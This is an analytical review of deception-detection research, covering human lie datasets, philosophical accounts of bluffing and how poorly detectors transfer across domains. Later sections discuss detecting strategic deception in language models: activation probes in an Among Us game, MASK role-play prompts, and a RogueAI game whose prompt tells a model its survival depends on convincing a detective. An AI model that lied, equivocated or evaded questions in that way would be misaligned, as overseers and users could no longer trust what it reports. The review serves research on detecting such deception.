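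| Dataset | Test texts | Always giving the commoner label | Best feature-based classifier | BERT relative | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFaBel, first German | 203 | 57% | 58% | 57% | 51% |
| DeFaBel, second German | 192 | 50% | 53% | 55% | 55% |
| DeFaBel, English | 150 | 50% | 53% | 53% | 52% |
| DecOp opinions | 500 | 50% | 74% | 78% | 62% |
| Other opinions | 400 | 50% | 66% | 62% | 51% |
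| Plans for the week | 328 | 55% | 63% | 70% | 57% |
| Single sentences | 1,434 | 51% | 58% | 72% | 71% |

No detector did clearly better than guessing on DeFaBel. The test sets are small enough for chance to move a score by seven or eight percentage points, but cross-validation on the much larger training sets gave similarly poor results. A shortage of training data can't be the whole explanation, because the detectors for the second set of opinions also had only 800 training texts and did better.

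Giving the language models examples helped on some datasets but not others. When GPT-4o-mini was given two truthful and two deceptive texts similar to the one it was judging, its accuracy rose from 66% to 76% on DecOp, but only from 47% to 49% on the English DeFaBel corpus. DecOp evidently contains some pattern that a model can learn from four examples.

DecOp's false opinions may be shorter because workers put less effort into them, which would be an artifact, or because people have less to say for a view they don't hold, which would be a real effect of deception. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that controversial issues produce stronger feelings than their neutral topics. Training on DecOp and testing on DeFaBel would help show whether the two datasets have anything in common. The 2025 paper includes plots of how trained models group texts from other datasets, but no scores for detecting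 deception across datasets.

### Models that believe almost everyone

The prompt for the language models stated that a writer could hold false beliefs, and that intention mattered more than accuracy. Even so, the models showed a strong truth bias. On the English DeFaBel test texts, Llama 3.1 8B recognised 99% of the truthful ones and 5% of the deceptive ones, a much stronger bias than people show.

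Velutharambath and colleagues examined the reasons Mistral gave for its incorrect judgments. It often judged a text honest because the claims seemed accurate or the tone seemed sincere. In four texts about camels, two writers argued that the humps store fat and two that they store water, with one honest and one deceptive writer on each side. Mistral judged all four truthful. It praised one writer for correcting the misconception that humps hold water, and another for correcting the misconception that they hold fat.

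Asking the models to reason step by step before answering reversed the bias in some of the smaller ones. These are results for the English DeFaBel texts, with the same detailed prompt apart from the instruction to reason first:

| Model | Deceptive texts caught: direct answer | Step by step | Truthful texts recognised: direct answer | Step by step | Accuracy: direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
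| Mistral 7B | 10% | 86% | 86% | 10% | 48% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 57% | 85% | 45% | 52% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 41% | 71% | 57% | 47% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 16% | 92% | 84% | 52% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 17% | 89% | 92% | 51% | 55% |

With the step-by-step prompt, Mistral switched from labelling almost all arguments honest to labelling almost all deceptive, and its accuracy hardly changed. The two larger models still labelled most arguments honest. The reasoning itself may not have caused Mistral's reversal, because the prompt also included the instruction to "first analyse the text for deception cues", which probably led Mistral to find some.

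All five models are now old. A current model might do better, but not if the texts contain no signal.

### Does the result extend to games?

None of the four comparison datasets comes from a game, so applying the DeFaBel result to games is an extrapolation. Velutharambath and colleagues discuss Diplomacy, Mafiascum and Box of Lies, and describe the stakes in such games as moderate, but they ran their comparison on datasets collected in ways similar to DeFaBel. In their paper on the first corpus, they say that games produce more genuine intentions to deceive, though in narrow domains.

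The participants in DeFaBel had very little at stake. The English survey offered 50 pence for convincing arguments but paid everyone whatever they wrote. According to the instructions, the arguments would appear in a public forum, which may have added some pressure. But nobody questioned the writers or replied to them, and the survey openly described the task as an exercise in arguing a position. A Diplomacy player who lies has to keep an ally's trust for weeks and may lose the game if the lie fails. Velutharambath and colleagues accept that lies with higher stakes or stronger emotions could leave clearer traces.

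The task also left little room for cues such as sensory detail. An argument about camels or fortune cookies doesn't describe a memory, so honest and deceptive writers both have to build a case from what they know. To explain their results, Velutharambath and colleagues similarly suggest that persuasive writing demands the same fluency and coherence from everyone, which may hide differences that lying would otherwise make. This could also apply to a Mafia player building a case against someone, but it applies less well to a player who promises not to attack.

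Some evidence already contradicts the strongest version of the claim, that written deception leaves no trace. De Ruiter and Kachergis's detector beat chance on Mafiascum, though it may have responded to effects of being Mafia other than deception. Its AUROC on documents of under 1,000 words was 0.547, which corresponds to only about 53% accuracy on a balanced dataset.

DeFaBel texts are much shorter still, averaging 72 to 90 tokens, and the test sets are far too small to distinguish 53% from 50%. The scores are therefore consistent both with lies having no signal and with a faint signal that takes thousands of words to detect.

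## Whether a lie that the rules permit shows intent to deceive

A Diplomacy player who lies to an ally seems to show a clearer intent to deceive than a DeFaBel participant who argues against their own view because a survey asked them to. But the ally has agreed to play a game in which people say false things to each other, and some philosophers hold that saying something false to a person who has agreed to this is not lying.

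### What a "deceptive" label records

A message may be labeled deceptive because the writer meant that message to mislead, because the writer had a standing aim to mislead, or because the task called for a falsehood. These often occur together, but not always. A Mafia player with a standing aim to mislead probably has no such intent when posting a reminder about the voting deadline. A Diplomacy player who has dealt honestly with an ally for weeks may send a single message meant to deceive. A worker paid 25 cents for a false opinion can hand one in without caring whether anyone believes it.

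| Dataset | Who decides that there will be deception | What the label mainly records |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | The sender, message by message | Intent behind one message |
| WOLF | The model that is speaking | Intent behind one statement, as the model reports it |
| Mafiascum | A random draw of roles | A standing aim |
| Box of Lies | The player, after seeing the object | Intent for false descriptions, a standing aim for the rest |
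| DOLOS | The card the player reads | A task |
| DecOp | The researchers | A task |
| AVCORP | A program or another model | A task |
| DeFaBel | The researchers, who assign the position | A task, sorted by what the writer believes |

Roles and tasks overlap, since a person who draws the Mafia role has also received a task. But the role gives players only a goal and lets them choose their lies, whereas DecOp's instructions specified which opinions to falsify. A person told to deceive can still intend to, as an undercover police officer does. A task label gives less evidence of intent, though, because the label would be the same even if the writer didn't care whether anyone was deceived.

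### Whether a bluff is a lie

The philosopher James Mahon, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on lying, has refined the traditional definitions of lying and deceiving. He holds that people who say something they believe is false are lying even if they only want the listener to think they are sincere. Deceiving someone, in his view, requires bringing about evidence for the false belief. Neither definition includes a condition about permission. A poker player who says "I have aces" while holding nothing, hoping the others will fold, is lying. If the others believe the claim, the player has also deceived them.

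Other philosophers think that lying also requires a breach of trust. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan distinguish stating something from asserting it. Speakers assert something only if they believe the circumstances justify the listener in taking them to be sincere, and only assertions can be lies. Kant's example is a thief who grabs a man by the throat and asks where his money is. On this view, the man isn't lying if he says he has none, because the thief has no right to expect the truth.

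In *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (1993), Thomas Carson similarly argues that bluffs in bargaining typically aren't lies. His example is a seller who would take $80,000 for a house but tells a buyer that $90,000 is the lowest acceptable price. On his later account, a statement is a lie only if the speaker guarantees that it is true, and hardened negotiators who expect each other to misstate their positions give no such guarantee. In the seventeenth century, Hugo Grotius held that a lie violates the listener's right to judge freely, and that someone who expressly agrees to hear untruths has given up that right.

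Carson objects that, on Chisholm and Feehan's definition, a notorious liar can't lie to people he knows distrust him. According to the encyclopedia entry, Carson's own definition seems to have the same result. Charles Fried thinks the man with the thief's hand at his throat does lie, but justifiably. Alan Strudler, whose reply Mahon describes in *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying*, distinguishes being trustworthy from being credible. Whatever the thief thinks of the man's character, he may believe him because frightened people usually tell the truth. Likewise, a Diplomacy player may distrust a neighbour but still believe an offer because the neighbour badly needs help.

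The dispute is mostly about the word "lie". Kenneth Kemp and Thomas Sullivan hold that a false answer to a murderer asking where a fugitive is doesn't count as a lie. They describe this as a case in which "saying what is false with the intent to deceive is not lying". *The Moral Poker Face* treats bluffing as a type of deception, permissible when the players know it is part of the game. A dataset could therefore label a bluff "deceptive" even if Carson is right.

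Players who know the rules can still be deceived. The economist Joel Sobel shows in *Lying and deception in games* that a listener who ignores a message can't be deceived by it, but a listener with accurate beliefs about the game can be if the speaker has private information. A player may know exactly how often opponents lie but not which of their messages are lies.

### A broken promise and a toaster oven

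Suppose Germany promises to support an Austrian army but has already decided to attack it. Germany is saying something it believes is false about its own orders and wants Austria to believe it. By Mahon's definitions, that is a lie, and if Austria relies on the promise, Germany has also deceived it. If Germany meant the promise and changed its mind the next day, it neither lied nor deceived Austria. If players label honestly, the sender labels in the Diplomacy dataset correctly mark the first promise as a lie and the second as truthful.

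The trust-based accounts give the same answer surprisingly often. Senders marked only about 5% of the messages as lies, and recipients believed most of those too. A sender who knows this can reasonably think the circumstances justify the recipient in believing the message, which is what Chisholm and Feehan require for an assertion. A Face to Face Games column similarly argues that lying works in Diplomacy because few people expect anyone to act immorally to win a mere game.

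This doesn't settle every case. Promises made just before a likely betrayal may be false much more than 5% of the time, and two experts who have repeatedly betrayed each other may resemble Carson's negotiators. Grotius's test would also treat some lies with the same label differently. Diplomacy players agree to be misled about armies, but perhaps not about whether an opponent failed to reply because a relative was sick.

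In Box of Lies, by contrast, when a guest falsely tells Jimmy Fallon that the box contains a toaster oven, Fallon knows that the description may well be false, because the point of the game is to guess whether it is true. About half of the descriptions are false, so the guest's word gives him little reason to believe it. On Chisholm and Feehan's account, the guest therefore hasn't asserted anything and hasn't lied. But the guest still wants Fallon to believe the description, and if he does, the guest has deceived him in Mahon's sense.

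Mahon's survey also distinguishes three kinds of bluff by the level of trust. In an ordinary bluff, the speaker says something false to an audience they think trusts them. In a double bluff, the speaker tells the truth to an audience they think secretly distrusts them, hoping not to be believed. In a triple bluff, the distrust is open, and the speaker says something false to an audience that expects a double bluff. A Diplomacy player who betrays a loyal ally is making an ordinary bluff. In Box of Lies, distrust is open from the start, and a guest who makes a true description sound invented is trying something like a double bluff.

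### Paying players for each person they fool

Barsever, Steyvers and Neftci (2022), in *Building and benchmarking the motivated deception corpus*, tried to make lies written on request more like lies people tell in earnest. They had students play Two Truths and a Lie online. In each of ten rounds, a player got a topic, such as family or exams, and wrote two true stories and then a false one, with two minutes for each story. Another player saw the stories in random order and tried to pick the lie. The guesser won a dollar for a correct guess; otherwise the writer won it. Everyone also received $7 for taking part. The corpus has 3,144 true stories and 1,572 false ones, averaging about 30 words each.

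Barsever and colleagues argue that people paid for any false text have little reason to make it convincing, and that the reward makes lies more realistic. The dollar reward also strengthens the case for intent, because it gives writers a reason to want their stories believed, while the rules only require the stories to be false.

The evidence that the lies are more realistic is weaker, because no comparison group played the same game without the reward. Barsever and colleagues compare their corpus with the standard collection of genuine and fake hotel reviews. Their classifier was 93.6% accurate on the reviews but only 53.9% on equal numbers of true and false stories. The lies in the stories may be more convincing, but the gap may also arise because the genuine and fake reviews came from different writers and websites, which makes them easier to tell apart.

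Barsever and colleagues also tested their classifier on LIAR, a collection of statements by politicians and other public figures, labelled by fact-checkers. It was 53.6% accurate after training on the game stories and 47.2% after training on the hotel reviews, where guessing would score 50%. They conclude that the game stories are closer to natural deception. But 3.6 percentage points above guessing is a small lead, and LIAR's labels show whether a statement was accurate, not whether the speaker believed it. Word use in the game stories was also much closer to that in LIAR (0.995, against 0.799 for the reviews, where 1 means identical). That comparison covers true and false texts together, so it doesn't show that the lies are alike.

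DIFrauD, a benchmark for detecting fraud, includes only malicious lies that cause real harm. This rule would exclude the lies in all the game datasets. The rule makes sense for a tool meant to catch phishing emails, but it doesn't test for intent, because people can intend to deceive without harming anyone, as when a friend lies about a surprise party.

### Whether permission changes the cues

Permitted lies may be harder to detect because a player who breaks no rule has less cause for guilt or fear of punishment. Any cues from those feelings should therefore be weaker, though cues from the effort of inventing a story might remain.

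The Motivated Deception Corpus fits this expectation, since its true and false stories are very similar:

| Measure | True stories | False stories |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 30.17 | 31.25 |
| Nouns | 18.83% | 18.85% |
| Verbs | 18.32% | 18.42% |
| Adjectives | 6.12% | 6.22% |
| Possessive pronouns | 3.38% | 3.67% |

Barsever and colleagues say the biggest difference is in interjections, which are almost twice as common in the true stories. But their percentages imply only about ten interjections in all the true stories and three in all the false ones. Players picked the lie from a set of three stories 35.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A classifier given the same choice was right 41.2% of the time.

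Some permitted lies are much easier to detect than others. People wrote both the false opinions in DecOp and the deceptive arguments in DeFaBel on request, so permission can't explain why detectors do well on DecOp but no better than guessing on DeFaBel.

None of this isolates the effect of permission. Isolating it would require the same people to tell similar lies with and without permission, but the game datasets label only lies that the rules allowed.

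Barsever and colleagues may have come close to comparing forbidden lies with permitted ones by accident. Their rules required the first two stories to be true, so inventing one of them was a forbidden lie. They removed 17 of 177 players for suspicious behaviour, such as submitting "true" stories that contradicted each other. Comparing those stories with the same players' permitted lies would be a more direct test, though a very small one. Any forbidden lies the researchers missed are still in the corpus, labelled as truths.

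Cues may also differ from one liar to another. Barsever and colleagues gave BERT a true story and asked whether a second story was a lie. It was 79.9% accurate when the same player had written both in the same round, but only 56.0% when the stories came from different sets. This could mean that lies are recognizable only by comparison with the same person's honest writing. But each false story appeared in two of the same-player pairs, and the paper doesn't mention keeping those pairs together when dividing the data. If one pair was used for training and the other for testing, BERT could have memorized the answer.

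### When a model's deception is strategic

Intent is even harder to establish in language models. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a detector for strategic deception. Strategic deception means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. Testing a detector for it requires some examples that are definitely strategic deception and some that definitely aren't.

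One scale for classifying deception comes from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its appearance and can't stop doing so. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. Of these three examples, only a poker player's bluff is strategic, because the player bluffs to affect what the opponent will think and would act differently if the opponent held different beliefs.

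On one view, whether a lie shows intent to deceive depends on whether the behaviour responds to the other person's beliefs, even in a game like poker, where the rules allow bluffing. Researchers can test this by changing those beliefs. A dog that keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, for example, is probably following a habit. Similarly, if a model playing Werewolf still claims to be a villager after everyone has seen proof that it is a werewolf, it may just be repeating what werewolves usually say.

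Role-play raises a different problem, because an actor who says false things on stage isn't trying to deceive the audience. Smith and colleagues discuss an example from MASK, a set of honesty tests for models. The prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House after a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but it also described its ramrod posture and calm expression, as if it were writing a story. Smith and colleagues also asked models how likely they were to see such prompts in real use, and most models found most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. In a separate test, Gemini often guessed that MASK prompts came from AI researchers.

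This isn't conclusive, because asking whether a scenario is realistic may prompt the doubt. But it makes the label uncertain, because a model that takes the scenario to be fiction may not be trying to deceive anybody.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. When the prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini stopped claiming to be Qwen as soon as they told it to stop role-playing. Gemini's false claim to be Qwen might therefore be sincere in the first case and role-play in the second.

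Intent to deceive is hard to establish in games between models because the prompt assigns a role, the setting is openly fictional, and it isn't clear that any player holds a belief the model could make false. The case for intent is stronger when a person is also playing to win, because that person can end up wrong about who the werewolf is.

Smith and colleagues nevertheless think games could be useful for testing a detector without labelling individual lies. Two equally good players should each win half their games. If one of them gets a lie detector and starts winning more often, the detector is providing useful information. Smith and colleagues warn that in Werewolf, whether lying is a good strategy depends heavily on a player's role, so a detector could succeed just by checking the role. They suggest testing it on related games as well. Current models may also need private notes to lie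 well, and anyone who can read those notes has little need for a detector.

### Detectors that read a model's activity in Among Us

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tests probes on a text version of the video game of the same name. Most players are crewmates, who have tasks to complete. A few are impostors, who try to kill the crewmates without being caught. Players periodically meet to discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject.

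The probes learned from questions paired with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest model. Without further training on the game, they had AUROCs above 0.95 on it, even when they had only the deceptive statement and not the reasoning before it. This is far better than any text-based detector has done on human games. The probes' training data contained no games, so they can't simply have learned the game's vocabulary.

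In a post about *Among Us*, the researchers call the deception natural because the prompts explain only the rules and objectives and don't demand lies. In this respect it is more like Mafia than DecOp. But the prompt tells the model that it is an impostor, and an impostor can hardly win without misleading other players. The prompts used to train the probes also assigned the model an honest or dishonest character. The probes may therefore detect that a model has a deceptive role, whether or not a given statement is a lie.

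*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason for this concern. Its probes were also trained on instructed deception, with honest and deceptive examples that had the same answers and differed only in their instructions. Three of the five probes scored a perfect AUROC of 1 on examples of the same kind, and all but one scored above 0.95 on a new dataset with the same design. But on role-playing scenarios in which the answers themselves differed, the best score was 0.706. A probe from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, scored 0.964 on role-playing with the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, so the weakness may be partly due to model size.

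A stricter test would use true and false statements by the same impostor. The role would then be constant, so a probe that detected only the role would score about 0.5.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) use labels that fit such a test better. They try to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes are false, which avoids the question of intent. Their training data consist of 163,016 transcripts, some from deception games played with Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's software. To avoid guessing what a model believes, they use cases in which it contradicts a fact established earlier in the same transcript. The same approach fits the false descriptions in Box of Lies, because a player who has seen the object knows that it isn't a toaster oven. By this definition, an impostor's true remark isn't a falsehood, whatever the impostor is trying to achieve.

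A drawback is that misleading statements that are true don't count, as Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge. That could exclude much of the deception in games. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied 1,100 games of Among Us between models and found that their deception was mostly equivocation, with few outright lies. Outright lies are also rare among the tactics that Saad and colleagues gave the Evil players in AVCORP.

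Role-play is also still a problem. Smith and colleagues point out that one could count everything a role-playing model says as knowingly false, even when its character is telling the truth. One could also argue that fiction can't be false. The choice between these views affects whether "I was in the storage room" is a lie when no storage room exists.

### A model that may lie but doesn't have to

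RogueAI, the game in which festival visitors questioned two copies of GPT-4.1, was designed to let the model choose whether to lie. Candussio and colleagues contrast it with the riddle of two guardians, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. A single well-chosen question solves the riddle because the liar must always lie. In RogueAI, the deceptive copy can tell the truth whenever that is more convincing.

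Both copies had a reason to be persuasive, because their prompt said, "Your survival depends on convincing the detective to keep you on". A lie told under these conditions is better evidence of strategy than one the model was instructed to tell. But the prompt also makes the deceptive copy guilty of the crime in the story, and a guilty suspect in a detective story is expected to lie, so the model could be following the plot.

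The labels can't show whether a permitted lie was meant to deceive, because they depend on the role. Every answer from the deceptive copy counts as deceptive, including the true ones. Nobody marked which answers were false, so it is impossible to tell how often the copy lied, or whether it lied more when a visitor was getting close to the truth. The differences that Candussio and colleagues measured, such as more hedging and more questions back to the visitor, suggest evasion at least as much as lying.

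The truthful copy could also be evasive. In a story about stolen bank passwords, it had an embarrassing shutdown that it was supposed to reveal only if a visitor asked about that period. Peskov and colleagues counted strategic omissions as deception in Diplomacy, so the same omission could have been labeled deceptive there.

Visitors did worst when the deceptive copy was playing a villain disguised as a superhero. They identified it in 46.7% of those sessions, compared with 59.9% for a story about a hacked email account and 55.4% for the stolen passwords, though differences this large could be due to chance. Questions about facts didn't seem to help. Visitors who asked about details such as times or access logs were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for those who didn't. Those who accused a copy directly were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the rest. Always choosing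 the copy that used fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time.

Candussio and colleagues think that visitors focused on what the copies claimed, but that the useful evidence was in how they spoke. A copy might speak differently because it was lying, had something to hide or was playing a villain. Letting the innocent copy lie too would help separate these explanations, since it would have the same freedom but no crime to conceal.

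## How the rules of a game limit what a detector learns

In RogueAI, the deceptive copy of GPT-4.1 could choose when to lie, but the rules had already made it guilty and marked all its answers as deceptive. The rules of other games also restrict the lies that end up in a dataset, each in its own way:

| | Diplomacy | Mafiascum | Box of Lies | DOLOS | AVCORP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may lie** | Every player | Every player, but only the Mafia have to mislead | The player with the box | The player with the card, if the card is false | Models playing Evil, as a program directs |
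| **About what** | Anything | Mostly their role and whom they suspect | The object in the box | An event in their own life | Their side and the quests |
| **What winning pays** | $24, split in a draw, plus $10 for the most successful liar | A win for the team | The round | The round | Nothing |
| **What being caught costs** | An ally's trust | Elimination, though the team can still win | The round | The round | Nothing |
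| **Unit labelled** | One message | Everything a player wrote in a game | One utterance | A clip of 2 to 19 seconds | One utterance |
| **Who or what sets the label** | The sender | The draw of roles | Coders who know the object | The card | The assigned role and tactic |
| **Lie share** | 5% | 23% | 82% | 54% | 40% |

(For AVCORP, the lie share is the proportion of utterances by Evil players.)

Rule-dependence is the degree to which a game's rules determine who lies, what they lie about, how often they lie and how the lies are labelled. It is highest in AVCORP, where a program decides nearly all of this before a model generates any text, and lowest in Diplomacy, whose rules allow lying but never require it.

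A game's rules affect how often players lie. In Box of Lies, honesty is no safer than lying, because a player loses the round whenever the opponent guesses correctly, and about half of the descriptions are false. A Diplomacy player caught lying may lose an ally for the rest of the game, so it makes sense to be honest most of the time and lie only when it matters. On Mafiascum, moderators decide how many players are Mafia, and de Ruiter and Kachergis found that the proportion of Mafia doesn't depend on the size of the game. These proportions are not a good guide to how often people lie elsewhere.

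A player caught lying faces few consequences outside the game, so a detector trained on these datasets can't learn cues that appear only when a liar fears losing a job or going to prison.

### Which labels follow from the rules

Velutharambath and Klinger write in their survey that for datasets based on strategic games, "the labels are assigned based on game rules". Velutharambath and colleagues repeat the claim in the DeFaBel paper. The claim is true of Mafiascum, partly true of Box of Lies and false of Diplomacy.

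One test is whether someone could work out a dataset's labels from the rules and a full record of the game, including the secret roles, the moves and the contents of the boxes. For Mafiascum, they could work out every label, because the label is just the writer's role. They could do the same for DOLOS if the record included the cards.

In Box of Lies, the record is enough to label descriptions as truthful or deceptive, but not jokes and questions. Soldner and colleagues labelled these deceptive by default, though leaving them unlabelled would not have contradicted any rule of the game.

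The record would hardly help for Diplomacy, because the senders supplied the labels. Velutharambath and Klinger say where the labels came from when they describe the dataset, which contradicts their general statement.

### Four ways to fail in a new setting

Let $x$ stand for the features of a text and $y$ for its label. A detector estimates $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the text. The probability of a text and label occurring together can be written in two ways:

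$$P(x, y) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

Any of these terms can differ between the training data and the new setting, and the label itself can change its meaning.

| What differs | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How frequent lies are | $P(y)$ changes, $P(x \mid y)$ doesn't | Lies make up 82% of utterances in Box of Lies but 5% of messages in Diplomacy |
| Topics and vocabulary | $P(x)$ changes, $P(y \mid x)$ doesn't | "Sevastopol" is a clue in Diplomacy but useless for hotel reviews |
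| Which way a cue points | $P(y \mid x)$ changes | Complicated sentences suggest lying in Bluff the Listener but honesty in DecOp |
| What "deceptive" means | $y$ becomes a different label, $y'$ | A Mafia player's greeting counts as deceptive, but an evil Avalon player's usually doesn't |

When a detector trained on Mafiascum is tested on Diplomacy, the share of lies is lower, the texts are much shorter and the labels are of a different kind. Because all three change at once, a poor score doesn't show which change caused it.

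### When lies become rarer

Suppose a detector catches 70% of lies and wrongly flags 30% of truths, and that these rates stay the same everywhere. If $p$ is the lie share, the proportion of its alarms that are right is

$$P(\text{lie} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.7\,p}{0.7\,p + 0.3\,(1-p)}$$

For every 1,000 items, this gives:

| Setting | Lie share | Lies caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
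|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box of Lies, by utterance | 82% | 574 | 54 | 91% |
| Box of Lies, by round | 57% | 399 | 129 | 76% |
| Mafiascum | 23% | 161 | 231 | 41% |
| Diplomacy | 5% | 35 | 285 | 11% |

The detector is equally good in every row, and the two rows for Box of Lies describe the same videos. In Diplomacy, a detector that catches 70% of lies would have to wrongly flag fewer than 4% of truths for half of its alarms to be right.

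If only the lie share differs, recalibration can correct the detector's probabilities without any retraining. The odds that a text is a lie are multiplied by the ratio of the new odds of lying to the old:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{p_{\text{new}}/(1-p_{\text{new}})}{p_{\text{old}}/(1-p_{\text{old}})}$$

A detector trained on Box of Lies might give a statement a 90% chance of being a lie, or odds of 9 to 1. At Diplomacy's lower share of lies, the same evidence supports odds of only about 0.10 to 1, or a 9% chance. Recalibrating the detector makes its probabilities more accurate but doesn't change how it ranks texts, so its AUROC stays the same and it gets no better at telling lies from truths.

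Recalibration also requires an estimate of the new lie share, which can be calculated from the number of alarms without new labels. If the detector above flags 32% of messages, the lie share should be (0.32 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 5%. But if it flags 34%, the estimate doubles to 10%, so a small error in the assumed rates would make the estimate useless.

### Unfamiliar topics and words

A detector that has learned to associate messages about Sevastopol with deception has little it can use in a text about hotel rooms. One remedy is masking, which replaces words specific to one domain with placeholders so that the detector has to use the rest of the text. Verma, Dershowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-independent deception*, suggest masking along with domain-adversarial training, which discourages a network from using features that reveal which dataset a text came from. This training can include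 texts from the new setting even if they haven't been labelled as deceptive or honest.

Methods that remove a game's vocabulary help only if some useful cue remains. In Diplomacy, casual words and assurances of sincerity might survive masking, but they were weak cues even before it.

A successful test on new topics can also be misleading. *Rift* (2026) describes probes trained on a small language model's lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested on the other two. All six tests gave a perfect AUROC of 1. But the lies all followed the same template, and the researchers acknowledge that the probes may have learned the template instead of anything about deception. They suggest training on one format of deception and testing on another. Testing a Diplomacy detector on a different map of the same game would have a similar weakness.

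### Cues that reverse

The Gunning fog index estimates how hard a text is to read from its sentence length and share of long words. In Velutharambath and Klinger's figures, harder texts are more often deceptive in the radio stories of Bluff the Listener (a correlation of −0.21 with honesty) but more often truthful in the opinions of DecOp (0.25). A detector that learned this cue from the radio stories would apply it in the wrong direction to the opinions.

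The people playing can matter as much as the rules. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which liars from individualistic cultures used fewer first-person pronouns, while liars from collectivistic cultures used more. The same cue could therefore indicate lying in one group and honesty in another, even when both play the same game.

Fixing this takes labelled examples from the new setting. Recalibration and masking can't fix it, because unlabelled texts don't show whether a cue indicates deception or honesty. A few dozen labelled examples may be enough for a strong cue. On Mafiascum, a random Mafia player uses "but" more than a random townsperson about 54% of the time, and a rough calculation suggests that a cue this weak needs about 350 documents from each side.

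If every cue reversed, the detector would be reliably wrong, and its users could reverse its answers. More likely, some cues reverse and others don't, so they partly cancel out and the detector scores near chance, as it would if it had learned nothing.

### When "deceptive" means something else

Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, distinguish deception about a text's literal content, the writer's authority and the writer's intentions. A false description in Box of Lies is deceptive in its content. Someone who reviews a hotel without having stayed there is pretending to have authority, even if they believe the hotel is good and everything they write about it is accurate. A Mafia player who correctly accuses a partner to look innocent is hiding an intention.

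There is no reason to expect the same words to reveal all three. A detector could spot invented objects very well and still fail to flag a true accusation made for a bad reason.

Fixing this requires new labels that match the kind of deception the detector is meant to find. Box of Lies would be fairly easy to relabel, because researchers could watch the videos again, keep the descriptions and drop the small talk. Mafiascum is much harder, because nobody can now ask the players which of their old posts were meant to mislead. Coders could mark false claims about roles, since the roles are known, but they would have to guess the purpose of a true remark.

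### Training on many kinds of deception at once

De Ruiter and Kachergis expect that a detector will need many documents from many contexts to work across them. In principle, pooling datasets should help, because a place name or a website's style is useful in only one dataset, while a general sign of deception would be useful in all of them.

Two early studies got promising results from pooling several kinds of deceptive text, but neither included games. In *A Domain-Independent Holistic Approach to Deception Detection*, Shahriar, Mukherjee and Gnawali (2021) pooled fake news, Twitter rumours and spam emails. They report an overall accuracy of 93.42% and suggest there may be a universal pattern of deception. *Exploring Deceptive Domain Transfer Strategies* reports that combining shared training with separate training for news, tweets and reviews raised F1 by up to 5.28%.

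*DIFrauD* pools more than 95,000 texts from seven domains: fake news, phishing, spam, job scams, political statements, product reviews and Twitter rumours. It contains no games, and its rule about real harm would exclude them.

A recent detector trained on it, *Verite!*, has a macro F1 of 0.851 and an AUROC of 0.949, but its test texts come from the same seven domains as its training texts. A simple model that uses only word frequencies has a macro F1 of 0.809 and an AUROC of 0.908, which suggests that vocabulary accounts for most of the detector's performance. Some of that vocabulary may indicate only the domain, which is itself a clue when some domains contain many more deceptive texts than others.

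### Results on unseen domains

In a more demanding test, Verma and colleagues trained 100 detectors on each of five DIFrauD domains and tested them on the other four. Of the 20 combinations, ten had an average F1 reliably above a coin flip's, and eight had one clearly below it. The researchers conclude that some signs of deception are universal and others are specific to a domain.

A coin flip is a poor standard for F1, because a program that flags everything always scores at least as well. The problem shows up in a separate test in which they trained one detector per domain. These are the results on phishing emails, with the last two columns calculated from the reported scores and the 40% share of emails that are phishing:

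| Trained on | Accuracy | F1 | Phishing caught | Honest emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 0.723 | 0.555 | 43% | 8% |
| Political statements | 0.505 | 0.601 | 93% | 78% |
| Fake news | 0.410 | 0.575 | Nearly all | 98% |
| Job ads | 0.396 | 0.565 | 98% | 99% |
| Nothing (flags every email) | 0.400 | 0.571 | 100% | 100% |

The detector trained on product reviews is clearly the best, yet it has the lowest F1. The one trained on fake news flags almost every email. In the experiment with 100 detectors per domain, transfer from fake news to phishing counts as one of the ten successes, and transfer from product reviews to phishing as one of the eight failures.

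Verma and colleagues say that detectors trained on product reviews and fake news transfer well to the job ads, but the F1 scores above 0.95 that they report don't show this. Only about 42 in every 1,000 ads are scams. The detector trained on fake news is 92.6% accurate, so it makes about 74 mistakes per 1,000 ads, and its F1 for scams can't be higher than 0.53. The reported score must therefore be for legitimate ads, and a program that called every ad legitimate would score 0.98 on that measure.

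Reversed labels in the job data would explain this, as well as why a detector trained almost entirely on legitimate ads flags nearly every email as phishing. Verma and colleagues found and corrected reversed labels in their fake news data, so the mistake is easy to make. Seven of the ten successes involve job ads, for training or testing. The other three are detectors trained on fake news, two of which flagged nearly everything in the test with single detectors.

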